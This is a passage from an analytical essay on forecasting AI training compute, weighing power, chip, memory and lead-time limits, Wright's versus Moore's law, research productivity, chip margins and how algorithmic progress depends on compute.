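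Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, so training compute could keep growing by a factor of 4 each year until then. It expected power to become the tightest limit, followed by chips.

### How the assumptions have fared

Training compute has so far exceeded the study's trend. Growth of 4 times a year from mid-2024 gives 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP by mid-2025, and Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 is more than twice that. Developers have also begun to train in 8-bit arithmetic, as Epoch expected, and Nvidia now advertises 4-bit training speeds for its newest chips. Training across several sites, which was uncertain in 2024, is now an established method. Google has said it trained Gemini models in more than one metropolitan area.

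The assumption about a single run's share of AI capacity looks less secure. Epoch assumed that one run could use 26% of the total, but later estimated the actual share at about 2.5%. These figures do not conflict, because the 26% is what a determined company could use. But if the largest run took only 2.5% of the projected 30 GW, it would have 0.75 GW, well short of the 6 GW that the trend requires.

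Data has become harder to treat as a simple limit. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. In reinforcement learning, a model can generate much of its own practice material, so the formula linking compute to a stock of human text no longer covers the whole training run. Bengio and colleagues still list data and energy among the bottlenecks that could slow AI progress before 2030.

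Epoch left open whether anyone would pay for such large runs. It suggested that investors might be convinced if a model such as GPT-5 earned more than $20 billion in its first year. OpenAI's annual revenue run rate had passed $40 billion by August 2026, a year after GPT-5's release, though this includes all of the company's products.

### How much power the largest run will need

The 2024 study asked how much power a developer could get. A year later, EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the Electric Power Research Institute wrote with Epoch AI, forecast how much the largest runs would need if growth continued. It divided the growth in training compute by the two trends that reduce power demand:

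growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)

Longer runs reduce peak power because they spread the same work over more days. In the past, compute grew 4 times a year, run length 1.26 times and efficiency 1.4 times. Dividing compute growth by the other two gives power growth of 2.27 times a year, close to the 2.2 that Epoch measured directly.

For the years to 2030, EPRI assumed that compute would grow 4.2-fold a year and efficiency by 33% to 52% a year. The higher efficiency figure allows for a one-off doubling from 8-bit arithmetic. Run length would grow by only 10% to 20% a year. With the middle values, power grows about 2.6-fold a year, and random draws from the ranges gave 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold growth. Starting from 100 MW in early 2025, the largest run would need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030.

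The forecast exceeds the historical trend mainly because EPRI expected the length of training runs to grow more slowly while compute kept growing at the same rate. EPRI acknowledged that developers might instead accept slower growth in compute. If power kept growing 2.2 times a year and efficiency improved 1.4 times a year, but runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow 3.1 times a year. Epoch AI also cautioned that the forecast does not model supply constraints in detail and that its upper end may not be feasible by 2030.

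On EPRI's path, the largest training run would need roughly 380 to 610 MW by September 2026. That month, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating site, at about 946 MW. That site could therefore power a run somewhat larger than forecast, though xAI might not use all of it for one run.

EPRI also estimated that AI power capacity worldwide was about 10 GW in 2025 and would exceed 100 GW by 2030, with half of it in the United States. One of its lower scenarios used a Bloomberg forecast that spending on AI data centres would rise from $371 billion in 2025 to $525 billion in 2032. The five large American firms alone expect to spend more than that in 2026, even if a substantial part of their capex is unrelated to AI. If $371 billion buys about 10 GW, as EPRI assumes, the $755 billion forecast for 2026 would buy about 20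 GW.

### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

A developer who starts a long run commits to the chips and methods of the starting date. A competitor who waits can use better ones and still finish on the same day. If the compute and methods available at the start improve by a factor of e^g each year, a run of T years that ends on a fixed date achieves an amount proportional to

T × e^(−gT)

A training run yields the most effective compute by a given finish date when its length in years, T, equals 1/g, where g is the combined continuous annual growth rate of hardware and algorithmic efficiency. If hardware improves by a factor of 1.49 a year and algorithms by a factor of 3, g is 1.5 and the best length is eight months. If algorithms improve by a factor of only 1.5 a year, the best length is 15 months. EPRI cites a 2022 analysis by Epoch researchers that similarly put the maximum length at 14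 to 15 months. Competition to make frequent releases favours even shorter runs.

Recent frontier training runs have lasted around 100 days, so under a one-year limit, longer runs can raise a compute forecast for 2050 by less than a factor of four, however quickly they reach the limit. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* projects that frontier runs will reach a year in about March 2029, but it gives a 90% interval of 2028 to 2030 in one place and 2026 to 2036 in another.

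Once run length stops growing, developers can increase training compute only with faster chips or more of them. Epoch estimates that the computing power behind frontier runs has grown about 2.4 times a year, while that of the world's stock of Nvidia chips has grown 2.3 times a year. The largest run could outgrow the stock by taking a bigger share of it, but only for a few years. Epoch's trend for the training compute of frontier language models is 4.8 times a year. If growth fell to 2.4 times a year, training compute after ten years would be about a thousandth of what it would be on the original trend.

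### Longer lead times

Larger projects also take longer to complete. In its 2025 essay on lead times, Epoch AI estimated how the delay between planning a project and deploying the result grows with the size of the investment.

| Main task | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
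| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch expects investors to expand in steps, checking the revenue from each round before they pay for the next, so these delays add up. Because each round takes longer than the last, growth slows even if every round succeeds.

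Epoch's example is a laboratory with $15 billion of compute, roughly OpenAI's position in 2025, that expands its compute by a factor of 2.2 each year. On that trend, it would own a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. If every tenfold increase in scale adds a year to the lead time, the date moves to about 2035.

A simple calculation reproduces both dates. Suppose each round of investment multiplies compute by 2.2, and a round takes one year at first. If x is the number of tenfold increases needed and a is the number of years that each one adds to a round, the total time in years is

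t = (ln 10 / ln 2.2) × (x + ax²/2)

Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion makes x about 1.82. This takes 5.3 years with no added delay. With a full year of added delay per tenfold increase, it takes 10.2 years, and growth slows to 1.3 times a year by the end. Epoch also gives an estimate of eight months for the added delay and a plausible lower value of four months. These give 8.6 and 6.9 years, so the arrival date ranges from 2032 to 2035.

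The slowdown had not appeared at the leading laboratories by late 2026, when OpenAI's compute spending was tripling each year and Anthropic's was quadrupling. One reason may be that companies have not waited for the results of one round before starting the next. They have signed leases for data centres years before the buildings open, so several rounds overlap. Construction can also go much faster than usual. xAI built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days. Overlapping rounds avoid the delay, but they require investors to commit money before earlier results are known, a risk Epoch expected them to avoid. A year of disappointing revenue could make investors more cautious.

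### The chip forecast for AI 2027

Supply forecasts are easier to score when they give yearly totals, as *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) does. Dean published it in April 2025 as background to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems soon take over AI research. He assumed that chips would improve by a factor of 1.35 each year for a given area of silicon. He then estimated how much chip area manufacturers could produce, checking wafers, packaging and memory separately.

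Dean expected packaging and memory capacity each to double every year. He divided that growth by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make, so chip production would grow by a factor of about 1.65 a year. Chip performance would grow by a factor of 1.35 a year, and multiplying the two gives growth in computing power of about 2.2 times a year.

The table compares his totals for the world's AI chips with Epoch's count from January 2026. The last two figures are projections from Epoch's count, assuming it grows 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of chip sales.

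| End of year | Dean's forecast (H100-equivalents) | Epoch's count and its extension |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | more than 15 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | 38 million (extended) |
| 2027 | 100 million | 94 million (extended) |

So far the forecast has been close, though its level may be slightly too high and its growth rate slightly too low. However, the first comparison came only nine months after the forecast, and Dean already knew most companies' spending plans for 2025 when making it. The two counts also cover slightly different sets of chips.

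His spending forecast has been less accurate. He expected the world to spend $600 billion on AI data centres in 2026, but the five American firms' capex alone is on course to reach $755 billion. If the number of chips is about what he forecast, either computing power has cost more than he expected or much of the money has gone into sites not yet running.

Dean also forecast that the leading AI company would have 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, with growth of 3.4 times a year. Starting from his estimate of 460,000 for OpenAI at the end of 2024, that rate gives 1.6 million at the end of 2025 and 5.3 million at the end of 2026. Epoch's estimate of 1.7 million for OpenAI is close to the 2025 figure but would be far below the 2026 one.

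Dean's expectations for the years after 2027 matter more for long forecasts. As AI chips take up more of the most advanced production lines, he expected a shortage of wafers to slow growth in chip production to about 1.25 times a year. With chips still improving 1.35 times a year, annual production of computing power would grow about 1.7 times a year. After ten years of growth at 1.7 times a year instead of 2.5, annual production would be about 50 times lower.

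The wafer limit might arrive somewhat later. Dean estimated that AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's two most advanced groups of production lines in 2023. If wafer use for AI chips grows by a factor of 1.8 each year and the lines' capacity grows by 15% a year, AI chips would fill those lines around 2031. Other customers, such as phone makers, would have to give up their share of the capacity before then.

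### Memory, packaging and the grid in 2026

Chip sales indirectly measure how quickly packaging and memory have expanded, because nearly all leading AI chips need both. Dividing the 2.5-fold yearly growth in sales by 1.35 to 1.44, the range Dean and Epoch used for yearly improvement in chips, leaves production growth of 1.7 to 1.9 times a year. This is near the top of Epoch's 2024 range. It is also above the growth of about 1.6 times a year that TSMC had planned for packaging and that the memory maker SK Hynix had expected in HBM demand.

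The expansion continued into the summer of 2026. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $89 billion in the quarter to 26 July, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026). When Epoch wrote its 2024 study, data-centre revenue for a full year was $47.5 billion. Revenue overstates the growth in chip output if scarcity has raised prices.

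Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, reports that Nvidia's Rubin chip exchanges data with its memory at about 22 terabytes per second, compared with 8 for its predecessor, the B200. Rubin also draws roughly twice as much power. Memory makers therefore have to produce a design that is harder to make while they expand, a difficulty Dean's factor of 1.2 was meant to capture. Epoch's sales data hint that growth has slowed recently, which could reflect either a memory shortage or a lull before Rubin's arrival.

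Grid connections have the longest delays. Epoch reported in 2024 that connecting a new American power plant to the grid took about five years on average, while transmission lines took about ten years to complete and transformers took up to two years. Developers have partly avoided the delay by generating their own electricity. The first Colossus site ran gas generators before it had its full grid supply, and Meta planned three new gas plants for its data centre in Louisiana.

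The largest sites have still grown quickly. EPRI's August 2025 list of planned data centres gave no date for a gigawatt-scale xAI site in Memphis, but Colossus 2 was close to that size 13 months later. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, was due to reach 1.2 GW in 2026. Epoch's ranking had no operating site above 946 MW in early September, so Abilene had not reached its target by then. These cases show that a determined company can power one very large site, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the United States can add tens of gigawatts a year.

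### Energy models to mid-century

Few supply studies go beyond 2030, because factories and power plants for later years are not yet in anyone's plans. Energy economists do model the whole power system over several decades, but they have usually not treated AI as a separate source of demand. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, added an AI sector to the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), a long-run model of energy, land use and climate, and ran it for the United States. Electricity use in the sector is

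E = S × γ

Here S is the amount of computation and γ is the energy each operation uses. GCAM calculates S from income and prices. The main setting is the income elasticity, the percentage by which demand for computation rises when income rises by 1%.

Kim and colleagues project that AI data centres will use about 420 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, roughly a tenth of American electricity, assuming an elasticity of 2.5 and no improvement in efficiency. Raising the elasticity to 3.5 increases the 2050 figure by about 150%. Changing how strongly demand responds to prices alters that figure by no more than 5%, so they expect higher electricity prices to do little to restrain AI.

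The model has two regimes when energy efficiency improves over time. In the efficiency-dominant regime, the energy used per operation falls faster than the number of operations grows, so electricity use stays moderate. In the demand-dominant regime, computation grows faster than efficiency and electricity use climbs. If efficiency doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, demand dominates only at very high income elasticities. If efficiency improves more slowly, demand dominates even at moderate elasticities. How long the gains last matters as much as their speed, and can shift the change of regime by decades.

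In *Measured from the feed*, Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) show how growing demand can outweigh efficiency gains within a single service. They modelled AI video generation, which they estimate will use 724 gigawatt-hours in 2026. In their reference scenario, electricity use grows 74-fold by 2030 and peak power reaches 8 GW, as much as Epoch's central estimate for the largest training run. The number of videos rises 13-fold, and the extra electricity needed for longer, sharper videos exceeds the savings from better chips and software. If usage and quality stayed at their 2026 levels, the same technical gains would reduce electricity use by about two-fifths.

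GCAM's results cannot yet be used to test compute forecasts, because the model includes so little growth in compute. With efficiency fixed, computation only doubles between 2030 and 2050, in line with electricity use. If income grows 2% a year, matching the recent growth in chip sales would require an income elasticity of demand of about 46.

The amount of computation in Kim and colleagues' baseline also looks far too low. The baseline implies about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per joule, while Sharma estimates 10¹² for AI hardware in practice. It has the United States performing about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2050, but the world's 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 could perform ten times that in a year at 40% of their 8-bit peak speed. The two regimes are still useful for thinking about AI's electricity use, but they describe an economy in which the present build-out has already ended.

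### An energy ceiling for 2040

A simpler calculation can test whether growth in compute can continue. Sharma estimates how much computation a civilisation can perform per second by multiplying its power supply by the share it gives to computing and by the number of operations per joule. He concludes that energy does not limit computation today, since data centres use only about 0.24% of the world's primary energy. But exponential growth can use up the remaining supply within a few decades, so the conclusion may not hold in 2040.

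Data centres used about 415 TWh of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world total. The total was therefore about 27,700 TWh, an average of 3,160 GW. If supply grows 3% a year from that level, it averages about 5,070 GW in 2040. For AI, EPRI's 10 GW of capacity in 2025 becomes an average of 7 GW if data centres run at 70% of capacity. AI's average power in 2040 is then

7 GW × (growth in compute / growth in efficiency)¹⁵

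The table assumes that chips keep becoming 1.4 times more efficient each year, as leading AI chips have, and that the world's AI compute grows at the rate shown.

| Yearly growth in compute | Where the rate comes from | AI power in 2040 | Share of world electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.53 | spending limited to GDP growth | 27 GW | 0.5% |
| 1.69 | Dean's wafer limit | 115 GW | 2% |
| 1.87 | Cotra's path | 520 GW | 10% |
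| 2.5 | recent chip sales | 42,000 GW | 830% |

If chip sales kept growing at their recent rate, AI would need all of the world's electricity by about 2036. That growth therefore cannot continue until 2040 unless efficiency improves much faster or the world builds a far larger power system. The growth Cotra forecasts would make AI one of the largest users of electricity, but it is not obviously impossible.

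The formula also gives the fastest growth that a chosen share of electricity allows. If AI can use 10% of the world's supply in 2040, compute can grow an average of 1.86 times a year from 2025. Giving AI all of the electricity raises this only to 2.17, because a tenfold increase in power, spread over 15 years, adds little to the yearly rate. Efficiency matters more: at a 10% share, compute can grow 1.68 times a year if efficiency improves 1.26 times a year, the slower trend across a wider range of chips, and 2.02 times if it improves 1.52 times a year. Efficiency gains of 1.52 times a year would be hard to sustain, because they include the gain from lower-precision arithmetic, and developers cannot keep halving the number of bits.

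### What suppliers can build and what customers will buy

A supply limit can rule out a forecast that is too high, but falling below the limit is not evidence that a forecast is right. Cotra's forecast for the largest training run in 2030 is 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about a twentieth of what Epoch thought feasible, and the tournament superforecasters' forecast is lower still. Both are below the limit, although they differ enormously from each other. A forecast below the limit can still be too high if customers do not want that much compute at its price or if budgets run out first.

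Published supply estimates also partly reflect expected demand, not just physical limits. Utilities plan for the customers they expect, and TSMC expands packaging capacity for the orders it foresees. Epoch acknowledged that it had used projections of actual growth to estimate feasible growth, which made its power limits conservative. When demand is stronger than expected, suppliers revise their plans and the apparent limit rises.

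Companies can also pay to remove some bottlenecks. Epoch calculated that new gas power plants and their fuel would add about 20% to the cost of H100s priced at roughly $30,000 each. It expected this to reach 40% by 2030, because the price of computation was falling faster than its energy use. EPRI expected the two to fall at similar rates, which would keep the figure nearer 20%. Either way, a company that can afford the chips can probably afford the power, and the main obstacle is the time needed to build and connect the plants.

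Such a bottleneck can delay growth without ending it. Suppose compute grows 2.5 times a year, stops for two years while the grid catches up, and then resumes its old rate. Every later milestone arrives two years late, and compute stays at about a sixth of its original path. Because this proportional gap does not widen, it makes little difference to a forecast for 2050 that is already uncertain by several orders of magnitude. A permanent fall in the growth rate, such as the one Dean expects from wafers, widens the gap every year. Short-run shortages of memory or transformers are therefore weak evidence against a multi-decade forecast, unless they show that suppliers cannot expand at the required rate even with time to build.

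## Separating technical progress from investment and supply limits

If sales of AI chips slow down in 2028, it will be impossible to tell from sales alone whether factories can't meet demand, demand has fallen or chips have stopped improving. For a forecast to 2050, a temporary shortage matters far less than an end to technical progress. Compute forecasts usually avoid the problem by multiplying spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency as if each grew independently. But all three have grown quickly at the same time, and each may partly cause the others.

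### Time or cumulative production

Computing prices may fall with time, as in Moore's law, or with cumulative production, as in Wright's law. The two laws did almost equally well in hindcasts, and Devendra Sahal had shown why in 1979. Suppose yearly production grows exponentially at a rate g from a starting level q₀. Adding up everything made so far gives

Q(t) = q₀ × e^(gt) / g

so cumulative production also grows at the rate g. Suppose the price falls exponentially at a rate μ:

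P(t) = P₀ × e^(−μt)

Solving the first equation for time gives t = ln(Q/Q₀)/g, where Q₀ is cumulative production at the start. Putting this into the second equation removes time altogether:

P = P₀ × (Q/Q₀)^(−μ/g)

This is Wright's law with learning exponent w = μ/g. As long as production grows exponentially, the same prices fit both laws perfectly, so no amount of such data can show which one is true.

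For example, if output grows 60% a year and prices fall 30% a year, then g is ln(1.6), or 0.47, and μ is −ln(0.7), or 0.357. The learning exponent is 0.76, so each doubling of cumulative production cuts the price by about 41%. If output growth then drops to 10% a year, prices still fall 30% a year under Moore's law, but under Wright's law the decline eventually slows to about 7% a year (0.76 × ln(1.1) ≈ 0.07).

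Under Wright's law, the price decline slows gradually, because cumulative production keeps growing quickly for a while after yearly output slows. In this example, prices fall 26% in the first year after the slowdown, 14% in the fifth and 10% in the tenth. Over the decade, they fall about 5-fold, compared with about 35-fold under Moore's law.

Real data come close to Sahal's ideal case. In the records Lafond and colleagues used for their hindcasts, the cost of transistors fell 39% a year while cumulative production grew 79% a year. Sahal's formula gives a learning exponent of 0.86, close to the direct estimate of 0.85. The two laws also leave yearly fluctuations of nearly the same size unexplained. For transistors, their standard deviation is 0.24 under Moore's law and 0.23 under Wright's. For DRAM, both are 0.38.

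Putting time and production into one statistical model doesn't solve the problem, because cumulative production is a sum, which smooths out the ups and downs that might distinguish it from a steady trend. Lafond and colleagues derived an approximate formula for this effect, which implies that at 60% growth, cumulative production is only about half as volatile as yearly production.

Causation can also run the other way, because lower prices increase sales. Suppose prices fall 30% a year for reasons unrelated to production, and each 1% fall in price raises sales by 1.32%. Output then grows 60% a year, and fitting the data gives the same learning exponent of 0.76, even though experience making chips did nothing to lower prices.

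### Evidence from wartime production

An outside event that changes production can break the link between production and time. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American military production in the Second World War, when battlefield needs largely determined how much factories made. Output rose sharply, levelled off and then fell, instead of following a smooth exponential.

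Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer give the example of Ford's M-20 armoured car. Production began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month in September and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours of labour needed per car kept falling. Current output therefore can't explain the gains, although either time or accumulated experience could. To separate the effects of time and experience, they collected 152 monthly series on labour productivity, cost changes for more than 500 products, and indices of contract prices. They concluded that experience and a general time trend contributed roughly equally to the fall in costs.

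Products vary widely around this average. An earlier study of Boeing's B-17 bomber factory found that productivity stopped rising when production slowed, but the pattern did not hold across the larger dataset. Research on Liberty cargo ships found that new equipment accounted for much of the gain that earlier authors had credited to learning. None of these products resembles an AI chip, so the equal split is only a reasonable starting point.

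Even so, it would noticeably lower a compute forecast. On Epoch AI's recent figures, FLOP per dollar grows 1.49 times and sales of computing capacity grow 2.5 times a year. Suppose half of the gain in FLOP per dollar, measured in logarithms, continues regardless of production, and the other half depends on how fast production grows. If spending then reaches a ceiling and grows only 3% a year, FLOP per dollar ends up growing 1.30 times a year. Purchases of computing capacity grow 1.34 times a year, compared with 1.53 if hardware progress were independent of spending. Over ten years, purchases rise about 19-fold instead of 70-fold.

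### The research behind Moore's law

Neither law includes research, which also costs money. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) warns that a learning curve based only on production credits production with gains that came from research. A two-factor curve includes both:

P ∝ Q^(−w) × R^(−v)

Here R measures research effort, and v is the learning exponent for research. If production and research both grow exponentially, Sahal's problem recurs, because we can estimate only their combined effect from the data.

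Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research Moore's law has required. They used the law in its original sense, a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. They defined

research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing companies' research spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is the number of such people the money could have hired, though some of it paid for equipment. The data covered 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment. For companies with many kinds of business, they used patents to estimate how much of the research concerned semiconductors.

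Transistor density that doubles every two years grows at a continuous rate of about 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues treated this rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. Research effort rose 18-fold over the same period, so each researcher contributed one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate, a fall of 6.8% a year. With the research effort of 1971 and the research productivity of 2014, density would double about every 36 years.

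The factor of 18 depends on which research counts. In the 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues report an 8-fold fall in productivity when they count research narrowly and a 26-fold fall when they count broadly. Using Intel alone gives a 347-fold fall. Nintil, a blog that examined the data, questions combining Intel and the chip maker TSMC with companies such as Broadcom and Analog Devices, which may have done little to increase transistor density. It also suggests that some companies may have become worse at research. That would matter for a forecast because better-run firms could reverse the decline.

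Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the interpretation. After 25 doublings, chips are more than 30 million times as dense, so it is unsurprising that the next doubling takes more researchers. On this view, economists have no reason to treat constant exponential growth as normal. Even if the objection is right, a compute forecaster has the same problem, because the forecast assumes exponential growth and someone has to pay for the extra researchers.

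According to the headline figures, each doubling of density reduced research productivity by about 13%. If research effort stopped growing, each doubling would therefore take about 14% longer than the one before. Over 25 years, density would double seven or eight times instead of 12 or 13, so it would end up roughly 30 times lower.

A ceiling on spending could cause such a stop. If research keeps a fixed share of GDP, its budget grows with the economy, but so do researchers' wages. As a result, the number of researchers grows little faster than the population. Bloom and colleagues assumed that twice as many researchers produce twice as much progress, whereas *GATE* assumes that doubling research spending raises the growth rate by only a tenth. A freeze in research would therefore slow hardware progress much less in *GATE*.

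### Prices, margins and memory

Price-performance also depends on what sellers charge. Lafond and colleagues often had to use prices in place of costs, and they note that this biases the results whenever prices and costs change at different rates. For instance, a company might sell new products cheaply to gain customers or raise its margins during a shortage.

Nvidia's margins have risen enough to affect a compute forecast. Its accounts show that gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from about 57% in the year to January 2023 to 75% in the year to January 2025. This means its average price rose from about 2.3 times production cost to 4 times. If production costs per unit of computation had stayed the same, the higher margin would have raised prices by a factor of about 1.7. The growth in FLOP per dollar over those two years therefore probably understates technical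 progress.

Falling margins could later have the opposite effect. If competition pushed the margin back to 57%, buyers would get 1.7 times as much computation per dollar without any improvement in technology. That equals more than a year of progress at Epoch's recent rate. Even if Nvidia sold at production cost, buyers would get only 4 times as much as they do now, or about three and a half years of progress, and Nvidia would have nothing to spend on designing its next chip. Changes in margins can therefore distort a trend measured over a few years, but they can't sustain decades of growth. The margin figures cover the whole company, including its gaming chips, so the change for AI chips alone may have been different.

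Memory prices can also change FLOP per dollar when the chip itself hasn't changed. They rose steeply from late 2025, as AI companies seeking HBM competed with other customers for capacity at the same factories. How much of such a rise AI chip buyers pay depends on the seller's pricing. Suppose a chip costs $25 to make, including $10 of memory, and sells for $100. If memory doubles in price, the chip costs $35 to make. The seller could keep the price at $100 and accept a 65% margin, charge $110 to pass on the extra cost, or charge $140 to preserve its 75% margin. FLOP per dollar would stay the same, fall 9% or fall 29%, respectively.

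GATE may count scarcity twice. It derives its starting figure for FLOP per dollar from the H100's market price, which includes Nvidia's margin, and then adds steep adjustment costs for rapid expansion. A planner who ran the whole economy could build chips at production cost, so GATE may understate how much compute the first dollars of investment buy.

### When algorithms depend on compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled how a slowdown in compute would also slow algorithmic progress. They measured capability by METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that an AI agent completes with a given reliability. In the model, the time horizon depends on effective training compute, A × C, where C is physical training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Experiments improve the algorithms:

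growth rate of A = k × E^λ × A^(−β)

E is the compute used for experiments, k is a constant, λ measures how much experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If A grows at a constant rate, the effects of E and A on the right-hand side must cancel out. This requires

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

If experiments and training take constant shares of a developer's research compute, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute. Whitfill and colleagues also treat the time horizon as a power of effective compute, because time horizons and compute had both grown exponentially since 2019. The growth rate of the time horizon is therefore also proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth halves time horizon growth.

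Whitfill and colleagues tested the power-law assumption on Meta's Llama 3.1 models and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. The algorithms are nearly identical within each family, so comparing models in the same family should isolate the effect of compute. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in log time horizon within the groups of results, or 95% after adjusting for models trained on inefficient amounts of data. The researchers inferred most of the models' time horizons from other benchmarks, and they don't regard the test as decisive. The gains also levelled off slightly for the largest models.

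Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's past research compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For future compute, they used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. On this path, AI agents are forecast to complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay for one-month tasks is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. Allowing for the levelling off at large scale lengthens the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven.

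The model assumes that compute, not human or AI labour, limits research. It therefore excludes the possibility that AI systems rapidly improve their own software without more hardware. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth still cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%. AI systems that are capable researchers might weaken the link between compute growth and time-horizon growth much more.

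Recent measurements suggest that compute growth does not fully explain the growth in time horizons. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that time horizons doubled every seven months and that OpenAI's research compute grew at nearly the same rate, about 3.3 times a year. If that compute now grows 4.5 times a year (with spending tripling and FLOP per dollar rising 1.49 times), time horizons growing in proportion to it would double about every five and a half months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or about three months. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI's total includes compute for serving users and METR also measures other companies' models. But the gap is large enough to suggest that something besides compute, such as better use of reinforcement learning, has sped up progress.

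If the link holds, a ceiling on spending slows every other part of an effective-compute forecast. The table shows yearly growth once spending can rise only 3% a year. It uses Epoch's rate of 3.0 for independent algorithmic progress and a λ/β of 0.95, which Whitfill and colleagues take from an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

| Assumption | FLOP per dollar | Compute bought | Algorithms | Effective compute |
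|---|---|---|---|---|
| All factors independent | 1.49 | 1.53 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Half of hardware progress depends on production | 1.30 | 1.34 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Algorithms also depend on compute | 1.30 | 1.34 | 1.32 | 1.8 |

Over ten years, effective compute grows about 4 million-fold in the top row and 300-fold in the bottom row. The assumption about algorithms causes most of the difference and is also the least certain. Whitfill and colleagues used their framework to estimate past algorithmic progress at 3.5 times a year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37.

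### Using prices to tell supply from demand

Prices can help identify the cause of a slowdown in chip sales. If prices rise as sales slow, buyers are probably competing for too few chips. If prices fall, demand has probably weakened. Because the price of computing usually falls, any change should be compared with that trend. At Epoch's recent rate, the price of a given amount of computation falls about 33% a year, so a fall of only 10% would be a sign of scarcity.

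Measuring how far each side has shifted requires two elasticities, ε for demand and σ for supply:

shift in demand = change in quantity + ε × change in price

shift in supply = change in quantity − σ × change in price

Changes are measured as log differences from the trend. Suppose sales grow 1.8-fold in a year instead of 2.5-fold, and prices end the year 20% above trend. With a demand elasticity ε of 1 and a supply elasticity σ of 0.5, supply is 34% below its trend and demand is 14% below. If ε is 2 instead, demand is about 4% above its trend, and the whole slowdown comes from supply. The direction of the price change therefore identifies the main cause, but working out how much supply and demand each contributed requires a good estimate of how strongly buyers respond to prices.

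Chip sales have recently shown signs of a slowdown, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant, so analysts cannot yet apply this test. In the boom after 2022, Nvidia's sales and margins rose together, as one would expect if demand had grown faster than supply. Rising memory prices also point to scarce parts rather than weaker demand. If weaker growth in chip sales continues through 2026, this evidence would favour a temporary supply limit over Ord's argument that additional compute is no longer worth its price.

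Large buyers negotiate private discounts and sign contracts long before delivery, so published prices may not reflect a change in demand for a year or more. Prices also depend on expectations, because developers who fear a future shortage may order more chips than they currently need.

### Breaks and outside shocks

A sudden change in a trend can also help if its cause is known. According to AI Impacts, the trend in computing prices appears to have changed around 2010, after which a tenfold gain in computing per dollar took 10 to 16 years instead of about four. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort kept rising until their data ended in 2014, so a shortage of research seems an unlikely cause. Harder technical problems or higher margins could each explain the change, and nobody has separated their effects.

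Part of the slowdown may come from changes in measurement. The long-run series mostly count general instructions per second, while the later ones use peak arithmetic speed or a benchmark score. One dataset shows a tenfold gain every 5.6 years when measured by general instructions per second and every 7.7 years when measured by arithmetic speed. Progress had also been slow before, with computing performance improving by less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s, then by about 80% a year from 1980 to 2001.

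Since 2023, FLOP per dollar for AI chips has grown at a rate that would increase it tenfold in under six years. If production and research drive prices down, progress should speed up during a spending boom, as it did. But the speedup could also be a one-off gain from chips designed for AI, so it is weak evidence for Wright's law.

Export controls are the closest parallel to the wartime experiment. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which limits Chinese developers' compute for reasons unrelated to their own research plans. If algorithmic progress depends heavily on compute, Chinese laboratories should fall behind in efficiency as well as in scale. But they can copy methods that others publish, use stockpiled chips, and rent computing abroad. Outsiders don't know how much compute most of them have, so it is unclear how much the controls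 have reduced it. Whitfill and colleagues left Chinese models out of their estimate of algorithmic progress.

The same export controls could test whether supply limits chip sales. Losing Chinese customers reduces demand for Nvidia's chips but leaves its suppliers' factories unchanged. If other buyers took the chips and total sales stayed the same, supply was the limit, whereas a fall in total sales would mean demand was. But the government has changed the rules several times, Nvidia has sold weaker chips designed to comply with them, and demand elsewhere has soared, so anyone attempting the test would first have to estimate what sales would have been without the controls.

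### How independent are the models?

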